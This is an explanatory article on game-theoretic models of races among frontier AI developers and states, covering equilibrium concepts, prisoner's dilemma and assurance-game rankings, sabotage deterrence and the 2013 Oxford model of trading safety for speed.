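# Modelling deployment races among frontier AI developers: equilibrium models, counterfactuals and scenarios

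## What a model of a deployment race contains

A deployment race is a competition in which an AI developer gains by building or releasing a system before its rivals, but sacrifices some safety to do so. Frontier companies decide how fast to develop, how much to test and when to release, and each company's best choice depends on what the others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

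Researchers usually study such questions with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. The modeller specifies what the companies want, what they can do and what they can see, then works out which combinations of behaviour are equilibria, meaning that no company would do better by changing only its own behaviour. These models are poor at forecasting because small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

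### The parts

The players are usually two firms, sometimes more, and sometimes states. Nearly every model treats a firm as one player with one set of aims, which ignores disagreements within the firm.

Models differ more in the actions they allow. In the 2013 Oxford model, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* decide only when to stop, and can never restart. A companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets each firm pick any speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing) and change it at any time. In other models, the choice is when to release. The available actions matter because a model in which stopping is final cannot be applied directly to a six-month pause.

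Payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. They determine, for example, whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In both 2026 papers, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, until a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Modellers describe the risk of disaster with a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that the disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If λ(s) is the hazard rate at time s, the probability of reaching time t without a disaster is exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds). A constant hazard of 2% a year gives about an 82% chance of avoiding disaster for ten years, and 4% a year gives about 67%. Modellers must separately assume what causes the hazard, and this assumption determines whether the danger ends when development stops. In *Racing to Ruin* the danger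 comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it comes from having capabilities that are ahead of safety, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

A model also specifies the order of moves, what each player knows, and when they learn it. A firm that sees its rival pause can respond, but if it learns of the pause a year later, it will have spent that year acting on a guess.

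The last part is the solution concept, a rule that determines which combinations of strategies count as the model's prediction. A strategy, in the technical sense used here, is a complete plan for what a player would do in every situation the game allows, including situations that never arise.

### A leader, a rival and a pause

A small example shows why the unused parts of a plan matter. A leader moves first and either races or pauses. If it pauses, its rival sees this and then chooses whether to race or pause.

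| What happens | Leader gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races | 1 | 1 |
| Leader pauses, rival pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Leader pauses, rival races | 0 | 2 |

Solving such a game means working backwards from the last move. If the leader pauses, the rival gets 3 from pausing and 2 from not pausing, so it pauses. The leader foresees this and also pauses, because pausing gives it 3 rather than 1.

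If the rival's payoff of 2 rises to 4 and nothing else changes, the rival would race after a pause. The leader foresees this too, compares 0 with 1, and races. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The leader races because of how the rival would respond to a pause, but no pause ever happens, so even perfect records of the industry would contain plenty of data on racing and none on that response.

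The rival's own temptation leaves it worse off here. If it could commit in advance to answering a pause with a pause, it would get a payoff of 3. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, study this kind of commitment formally and show how a player can gain an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins.

The standard solution concepts all build on the best response, a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another, so no player gains by changing only its own. The original game, with the payoff of 2, has the equilibrium just described and a stranger one, in which the leader races and the rival plans to race if the leader pauses. This is also an equilibrium because the leader gets 1 by racing and would get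 0 by pausing, while the rival's plan does not lower its own payoff when the leader races.

The stranger equilibrium depends on an empty threat, because the rival would lose by carrying it out after an actual pause. Reinhard Selten's 1965 concept of subgame perfection rules out such equilibria. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies also form an equilibrium "after any possible 'history'", as Rubinstein puts it for repeated games. Only mutual pausing meets this condition in the original game, and only racing meets it once the 2 becomes a 4.

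Subgame perfection helps only if the players can observe enough of each other's moves. If the rival has to choose without knowing whether the leader paused, there is no point at which it knows it is facing a pause, and so no point at which to test its plan. The racing equilibrium then survives, so racing is again a possible outcome even though the payoffs have not changed.

Longer games usually need a further restriction. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, play is subgame-perfect and players base their choices only on the current state, which in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* consists of the two firms' capabilities and the level of safety. This makes the mathematics manageable, but it means a firm cannot punish a rival for breaking a pause last year, except to the extent that the breach affected today's capabilities. This limitation matters if reputations help sustain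 pauses. The paper also examines subgame-perfect equilibria in general.

Bayesian equilibrium applies when players hold probabilistic beliefs about things they cannot observe. Suppose the leader is unsure whether the rival's payoff from racing while the leader pauses is 2 or 4, and assigns probability p to 2. Pausing is worth 3p to the leader and racing is worth 1, so it pauses if p is above one third. The equilibrium is "perfect" when the players' later choices are also best responses to their beliefs and they update those beliefs consistently as play unfolds. A leader that pauses learns its rival's payoff, but a leader with p at 0.3 races and learns nothing, so it will race again if it faces the same choice next year.

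### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

People who argue about AI races often say what would happen if somebody paused. They can mean at least three different things, which we can distinguish using the example. In the version with the 4, the leader races.

One meaning is a deviation, which Fudenberg and Koh define in the standard way, as replacing one firm's strategy while holding the other firm's strategy fixed. If the leader deviates to a pause, the rival races, and the payoffs are 0 and 4. The rival's strategy is its whole plan, including its reactions, so its conduct may change a great deal even though its strategy stays fixed. Confusing strategy with conduct leads people to imagine a pause in which competitors carry on exactly as before, which is a deviation only in a model where they cannot react.

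A counterfactual can also change a rule or parameter and let everyone choose again. Suppose a regulator fines the rival 2 for racing while the leader pauses. The rival's payoff from racing then falls from 4 to 2, and when the game is solved again, both pause and get 3 each. So "if the leader paused, the rival would race" and "if there were a fine, both would pause" are both true of the same industry.

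The effect of a new rule, such as the fine, depends on who knows about it. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, built a framework for causal questions about games, which distinguishes changes made before the players select their strategies from changes made afterwards. Mishra and colleagues extended it to changes that only some players know about. If only the rival knows about the fine, the rival would pause if the leader did, but the leader still expects the rival to race, so it races. If only the leader knows, and it knows that the rival does not, it also expects the rival to race and makes the same choice. The fine has no effect in either case, because the leader will pause only if it knows that the rival knows about the fine.

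When a rule changes, the model may also predict more than one outcome. If Nash equilibrium is the only requirement, the game with the fine has both a pausing and a racing solution. Hammond and colleagues handle this by asking questions about the whole set of equilibria, for instance whether a change would raise a player's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

The remaining meaning is historical and concerns what would have followed if one event in a real or imagined history had gone differently, such as a particular laboratory pausing in a particular March. Political scientists have long argued over how to reason about this responsibly. Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) includes a chapter by Barry Weingast that approaches the problem through off-path behaviour, which is what players would do at points that equilibrium play never reaches.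 *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies* describes his later work on the American Civil War. Free and slave states had entered the Union in pairs, which gave each side a veto over national policy, but this arrangement broke down in the 1850s. Weingast used game theory to work out what would have followed from a different choice, given the interests of the people choosing.

Unlike the other two, historical counterfactuals need an assumption about how the unexpected event came about. In the game with the 4, a leader that understands its position does not pause. If it paused anyway, the pause may have been a mistake, in which case the rival races as planned, or the leader may have known that the rival's payoff was really 2, in which case the rival pauses. Supposing that the leader had paused does not settle which explanation is right. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "counterfactual" for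 a formal version of this kind of question, which starts from what was observed and changes something. They point out that answering it requires knowing the underlying deterministic relationships, a stronger requirement than for predicting the effect of an intervention.

### Off the path, and out of equilibrium

The rival's unseen reply is part of an equilibrium even though it never happens. Subgame perfection requires it to be the rival's best choice if the occasion arose. In non-equilibrium play, by contrast, the players' actual behaviour is not a mutual best response, because at least one of them imitates, makes mistakes or thinks only a few steps ahead about what the rival will do.

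The two can look identical from outside. In the original game, with the 2, a rational rival would answer a pause with a pause. If the leader wrongly gives that reply a probability of only one quarter, pausing seems to be worth 0.75, so the leader races and both get 1, exactly as in the game with the 4. Here it would be enough to convince the leader that the rival already prefers to match a pause. In the game with the 4, the leader has read its rival correctly, so more information would change nothing unless the rival's payoffs also changed or the rival could commit itself to pausing.

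Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players in games of this sort should reason much as the misjudging leader does, assigning subjective probabilities to every later move and then working backwards, as if facing a one-person decision problem. He contrasted this with the Nash approach, in which each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others actually do. His proposal seems a fair description of a company guessing what its competitors will do. Firms can learn to predict one another correctly through long experience, but they have no experience of replies that never get played, so equilibrium reasoning has the least support where the example depends on it most.

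An equilibrium model can, however, include irrational players. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. The rational firms respond optimally given that suspicion, and the result is a Bayesian equilibrium.

### What came from patent races

Economists developed most of these modelling tools around 1980 to study firms competing for a patent. The hazard rate was already central to their models, but it represented the chance of a discovery rather than a disaster.

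An early model is that of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*. As Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets it out, each firm i chooses a research effort x_i once, at the start, and pays a cost c(x_i). Its effort is its hazard rate, so it makes the discovery by time t with probability 1 − exp(−x_i t). The winner takes a prize V and the losers get nothing. With a discount rate r, and X for the sum of all firms' efforts, firm i's expected payoff is

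x_i V / (r + X) − c(x_i).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium in these single choices. Adding a firm lowers the effort of each but raises the total. In a variant by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, where firms pay for research as they go, adding a firm raises the effort of each. Vickers warns that the two results measure effort differently, the first as a lump sum and the second as a rate of spending. Still, whether one more competitor makes every laboratory hurry in these models depends heavily on how they treat research costs.

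In these models, past research has no effect on a firm's present chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets firms accumulate experience and requires subgame perfection. It considers a market where one firm could research at a profit, but two firms researching until the discovery would both lose money. If firms could commit, the follower could drive the leader out by announcing that it would continue no matter what. Without commitment that threat is not credible, and an arbitrarily small head start is enough to make the follower give up, provided it has no way of overtaking.

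A follower can catch up if the leader is slow to see what it is doing. In another of their models, each firm sees its rival's effort one period late, and can advance one step per period at low cost or two at high cost. A follower one step behind may still compete, since it can catch up before the leader notices. A follower two steps behind drops out, and the leader continues at the cheaper pace. As the lag shrinks towards zero, so does the deficit at which the follower gives up.

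Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, likewise found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, restored technological uncertainty and found in their main model that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap closes. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, studied rivals who cannot see each other's progress.

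The AI models keep several features of the earlier race models: the reward for being ahead, the hazard-rate mathematics, the requirement that threats be credible and the attention to delayed information. They also include a hazard of disaster that research itself creates and that is common to all the firms. Fudenberg, who worked on the 1983 paper, and Koh identify this hazard as the element missing from the earlier races. In a patent race, a firm loses the prize if a rival succeeds, and a firm that drops out has nothing further at stake. In both of the 2026 models, the hazard depends on the more advanced firm, and a disaster destroys both firms' profits. A firm that falls behind or stops altogether is therefore still exposed to the risks its rival takes.

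## What rivals want: prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Because a developer is exposed to the risks its rival takes, its decision depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or its rival races alone. Only two comparisons affect its choice, namely whether it prefers racing to holding back when its rival holds back, and whether it does when its rival races. People who disagree about whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma mostly disagree about the case where the rival holds back.

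### Three rankings

In this table, the first number in each pair is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Developer races alone | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Rival races alone | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 2 if both held back. This is the game's only equilibrium.

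The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives these payoffs for the assurance game, or stag hunt. A developer would rather hold back if its rival does, because 3 beats 2, but would rather race if its rival races, because 1 beats 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, as racing and pacing are in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models. A developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is r, restraint has an expected payoff of 3r and racing has one of 2r + (1 − r), so the developer holds back when r is above one half.

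In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both developers, so one that expects its rival to race holds back. In two equilibria, one developer races and the other holds back. In a third, each holds back with probability one half, so both race a quarter of the time.

A description of a situation often fits more than one of these games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But when the language model GPT-5.1 was used in that paper to match a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games, it matched the 604 risks that involved strategic interaction to an average of three games each. The instructions invited multiple matches, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that calling something a race does not establish how the racers rank the outcomes.

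### Deriving the ranking from risk and reward

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, derives the players' ranking of outcomes from beliefs about risk and reward. The players are two countries, such as the United States and China, each assumed to direct its own companies. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country then develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

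The country that comes first receives A and the other receives B. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and an assurance game (which the report calls a coordination game) if c is larger. The model therefore allows for both, despite the report's title.

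Take A = 12, B = 2 and x = 0.2, so that the gain from accelerating is 3. The table gives one country's payoffs under different assumptions about the cost.

| What happens | Cost 1 | Cost 5 | Cost 1 if one accelerates, 5 if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates alone | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Rival accelerates alone | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |

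A more valuable prize can offset a higher cost. If the cost is 5 and A rises from 12 to 22, the gain from accelerating doubles from 3 to 6. This exceeds the cost, so the prisoner's dilemma returns.

The last column departs from the RAND model, in which the full cost applies as soon as one country accelerates. In that model, a second country that accelerates adds no danger and improves its chance of being first, so it always accelerates too, and chicken cannot arise while c is positive. Abraham and colleagues list a cost that grows when both accelerate as a possible extension. Such a cost seems at least as plausible as their assumption, since two hurried projects create two chances of an accident.

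They also study a version in which the countries choose round after round until AGI arrives. Let p be the probability that it does not arrive in a given round. In the meantime each country earns C per round if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country must keep to one pace throughout, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

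Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation is easier to sustain when p is high, because the interim returns then matter more. That is true only if C is larger than F. If accelerating alone brings in more customers and revenue, F is larger, and restraint becomes harder to sustain the further away AGI is, even when the final payoffs alone would make the race an assurance game.

Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can punish each other. Suppose both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table above, the interim returns are 2 for joint restraint, 1 for joint acceleration, 3 for accelerating alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, joint restraint is never an equilibrium without punishment, but the threat of punishment makes it one as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about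 41%. Above that, too few further rounds are expected for the losses from punishment to outweigh the gain from accelerating alone.

A country can punish only what it detects, which is one reason Abraham and colleagues recommend verification and information sharing. They also want the two governments to establish common knowledge of the risks, so that each knows the other recognises them. The model already assumes much of this, since its two countries agree about the benefits and dangers of AGI.

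Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also models the United States and China, but with sabotage as the uncooperative choice. In the opening one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each worsens competition and instability. Conditions that could support cooperation, in this case on nonproliferation, appear only when he includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

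The two papers give different impressions of the effect of repetition. Abraham and colleagues point out that a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times leads to acceleration in every round. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so players have no reason to hold back then, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on to the first. Open-ended repetition can support restraint if the players care enough about the future. In both papers, cooperation becomes possible when the players see enough shared risk.

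### How much risk is enough

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a figure for how likely catastrophe must be before an agreement to stop makes sense. It responds to the claim, made by Hunter Ash among others, that the probability must be well above 50%.

In the essay's model, a side that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it gets W, and the other side loses the same amount. With probability q the winner loses control, and everyone gets D, a large negative number. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W + qD. This is worse than mutual restraint when q is above

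W / (W + |D|),

where |D| is the size of the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, roughly Ash's figure. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, and an agreement not to build would be an equilibrium. In the author's view, such an agreement would not strictly need enforcement, but each side would need assurance that the other was complying.

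Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about states. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that if both assumptions are right, a race would endanger states' survival by raising the risks of great power war and loss of control. They call this a trust dilemma.

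The essay's algebra is sound, and it refutes the idea that an agreement always needs a probability of catastrophe above 50%. But whether the stag hunt leads to restraint depends on how much trust it requires. Under the essay's payoffs, a side should hold back only if it believes its rival will do so with a probability of at least (1 − q)W / (q|D|). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that probability is 44% when q is 20%, 81% when q is 12%, and 100% at the threshold, where q is 10%. A side whose estimate of q is only slightly above the threshold is therefore in a stag hunt, but would still race if it thought its rival was 75% likely to hold back.

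This also brings back part of Ash's worry about what happens if the other side builds in secret. The harm from losing the race, which is close to "enmity" in the 2013 Oxford model, raises the trust required, though the essay is right that it does not affect the threshold. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 71%.

The ratio of D to W is hard to estimate. The essay cites Amodei and Elon Musk, who have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, as evidence that leaders could prefer mutual restraint. But at 10% they would prefer it only if they thought catastrophe was more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and the essay gives no such figure for either of them. A commenter objects that leaders might consider winning at least as good as catastrophe is bad if they expect to shape the whole future by it. The commenter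 adds that an individual leader might see fast development as the difference between dying of old age and living indefinitely. Mutual restraint would then be worth less than zero to that leader. If it were worth −W, the threshold for a ratio of nine would rise from 10% to 20%.

Cooperation also means different things in the essay and the RAND report. In the RAND model, a cooperating country still builds AGI, but more carefully, and c is the extra danger from hurrying. In the essay, a cooperating side doesn't build AGI, so the relevant danger is the whole risk of building it. Someone who puts that risk at 20% whatever the pace would see a prisoner's dilemma over speed and a stag hunt over whether to build at all, and these views are compatible.

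### What the developers say they want

The best-known evidence of how developers rank the possible outcomes is what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos in January 2026. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis about a pause that all the other big AI companies were willing to join, he replied, "I think so," according to Robert Wright's newsletter, which is excerpted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

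Amodei made his remark on a panel with Hassabis, who had suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good. The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI* quotes Amodei as saying, "I would prefer that." The Hindustan Times' *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* (2026) reports that when the moderator said Amodei could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

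Taken at face value, these answers show that both men prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. That rules out deadlock, the game in which players would rather all race than all stop. It doesn't distinguish between the three games in the first table, because players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in all of them. Telling those games apart requires knowing whether a developer would hold back once its rivals had actually done so. Chang came close to asking this, but she asked about rivals who were willing to pause, not rivals who had already paused, and she did not ask whether Hassabis would rather continue alone.

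Another reason talk is weak evidence is that in all three games a developer does better if its rival holds back, whatever the developer itself plans to do. A developer that intended to keep racing while others paused would therefore have good reason to praise pausing.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes the commercial pressures they face, with Anthropic and OpenAI competing for market dominance ahead of possible share listings. Amodei's plan also includes strict limits on chip exports. A slowdown that holds some competitors back more than others differs from equal restraint, and the two-by-two tables do not include it. We also cannot infer how a board or a government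 ranks the outcomes from a chief executive's own preference. President Trump, for example, rejected the calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

A developer's conduct would be better evidence of whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but only while its rivals are holding back, because a developer whose rivals are racing will race in either game.

### When each side misreads the other

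Suppose two developers both have the assurance ranking, but each believes the other has the prisoner's dilemma ranking. Each expects the other to race, so each races, and both get a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Each then sees the other racing, as it predicted, and has no reason to revise its belief.

Even an uncertain belief can have this effect. With the payoffs in the first table, a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back. It will therefore race if it thinks there is less than an even chance that the rival has the assurance ranking, even if it is sure that any rival with that ranking would hold back.

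Correcting one side's belief about the other may not be enough to prevent a race, just as a fine that only one player knew about had no effect. If Anthropic learned that a competitor had the assurance ranking, but the competitor still thought Anthropic would exploit a pause, both would race. Abraham and colleagues therefore ask for common knowledge, a stronger condition than accurate private intelligence.

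A developer can also trust its rival too much. If it wrongly believes its rival has assurance-game preferences, it holds back alone and gets 0, its worst outcome. In chicken, the danger is that each developer expects the other to give way, so both race and both get their worst outcome.

Sometimes the rivals really do rank the outcomes differently. In the forum essay's model, suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one side puts the risk at 5% while the other puts it at 30%. The less worried side races whatever its rival does. The more worried side would hold back if its rival did too, but if it knows its rival will race, its best response is to race as well. Raising the less worried side's estimate to 15% would turn the game into a stag hunt, whereas raising the more worried side's estimate to 40% would change nothing.

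### Deterrence by sabotage

If persuasion fails, a state might try to change its rival's payoffs by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The methods range from covert interference with training runs to physical damage to AI infrastructure.

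In the prisoner's dilemma of the first table, racing alone is worth 3 and mutual restraint is worth 2. If sabotage would leave a state with −1, and the state expects it with probability s, racing alone is worth 3 − 4s, which is less than 2 once s is above one quarter. A credible threat of sabotage with a moderate chance of success is therefore enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But if the threat applies only to a state that races alone, mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

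The threat of sabotage works only if the other side believes it, and deterrence has failed if the bombs or malware are ever used. Sabotage is therefore off-path behaviour, and subgame perfection requires that the threatening state would prefer to attack once a rival has made its bid. In the table, letting the rival race ahead leaves the threatening state with 0. If an attack would bring it 0.5, the threat is credible. If an attack is worth −2 because it would probably miss its target or start a war, a rival that works this out can ignore the threat.

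*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND author, makes this objection. It calls the idea useful and thought-provoking but says the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China can carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons.

Deterrence also requires the threatening state to leave a restrained rival alone. In Root's opening game, sabotage is the dominant choice, so neither side can expect restraint to protect it. Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If a state that holds back still faces a 20% chance of sabotage because its rival misjudges its actions, restraint is worth only 1.4, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter racing rises from 25% to 40%. A state that wants its threats to work therefore has to be good at recognising restraint as well as detecting a race.

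*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes instead that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, whatever course the technology takes. The paper does not present this as a way of slowing the race, but it could change how much trust restraint requires. In the assurance game, if the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 0.5, a player needs to be only one-third confident, rather than one-half, that its rival will also hold back. Some of that benefit would disappear if resilience also made racing alone more attractive.

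## Trading safety for speed: the 2013 Oxford model and its successors

Developers can skip some safety tests to save time and still run others, so they rarely face the all-or-nothing choice of the games above. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this trade-off. Its most surprising claim is that a race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The claim holds only for some values of the model's parameters, and a later version of the model narrows it further.

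### The set-up

Suppose n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5 scores 0.7, so it beats a more capable and more careful team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9, which scores 0.5. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

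µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to only a tenth of the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 0.25, the advantage is four times that gap, and the team that takes the fewest precautions usually wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

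In the model, enmity is the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from a disaster, with both losses measured from winning. In the previous section's example, losing is as bad as winning is good, and a disaster is nine times as bad as losing. Being beaten then means falling from 1 to −1, and a disaster means falling from 1 to −9, so enmity is 2/10, or 0.2. Even bitter rivals can therefore have low enmity if they fear the technology enough.

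In this model, some team always builds the AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, but it can't stop the race, either alone or by agreement with the others.

### Three states of knowledge

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

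To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety, and the same cap applies to the other two cases.

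When each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, safety depends on x. With two teams, a team of capability x wins with probability x/µ, and that is the cost, per unit of ε, of cutting safety. The gain per unit is se/(µ(1 − s′)), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The 1 − s′ is there because more capable teams spend some of their advantage on safety, which leaves the scores closer together than the capabilities and makes it easier to overtake. Setting gain equal to cost gives se = x(1 − s′), and s = x/(1 + e) solves it. For n teams the answer is

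s = x/(en − e + 1).

When all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Write Δ for the leader's margin in capability. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

s = Δ/e,

and this is the most safety the leader can afford without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

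The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 1.5 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 75% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 89% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 83% |

The first column follows the pattern the report is known for. Teams that know nothing choose a safety of 1.5/2, or 0.75. Teams that know only their own capability choose a safety of half that capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds of µ, or 1, so its safety averages 0.5. With public capabilities, the winner's safety equals its margin, which averages one third of µ, so its safety would average 0.5 too. But safety cannot exceed 1, which is full safety, so margins above 1 bring the average down to 0.48.

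In the second column, public information is safer than private. With private information, the winner's safety is its capability divided by 1.5. Its capability averages about 0.17, which gives a safety of 0.11. With public information, its safety is its margin over the second team divided by 0.5. That margin averages about 0.08, which gives 0.17. A second team that doesn't much mind losing will not chase a leader it can see is ahead, so even a small known margin lets the leader be fairly safe.

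Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know. They note an exception later in the report, and it is a large one. Under their formulas, public information is at least as safe as private information for any number of teams whenever µ is no larger than the enmity, e. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information remains safer until µ reaches about 1.67.

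For large µ, the original claim holds. At e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% when capabilities are private and 9.7% when they are public. With private information, a winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The probability that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ². With public information, even a very strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, and the probability of a close race falls only as 1/µ.

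Armstrong and colleagues suggest that outsiders might encourage teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep their knowledge secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which is a serious drawback if the race is an assurance game. Their result concerns only how capable a rival is. Models of stopping deal separately with whether a rival has actually stopped.

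### The reply that sets the leader's safety

In equilibrium, the leader wins and the second team does not try to overtake. But the leader's safety level, given by the formula Δ/e, depends on what the second team would do if the leader were more careful. An observer who saw only a careless leader and a rival that never got ahead might wrongly conclude that the leader was careless by nature. Emery, Park and Trager make the same point in a proof in their 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They show that the leader picks the safety level that leaves the second team indifferent between drawing level and giving up.

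With an enmity of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader's average payoff is 0.2, and the second team's is 0.1.

If the leader committed irrevocably to full safety, the second team would overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.9. The chance of disaster would be about 10%. Both teams would be much better off, with expected payoffs of 0.45 for the leader, which would benefit from its rival's success, and 0.9 for the second team.

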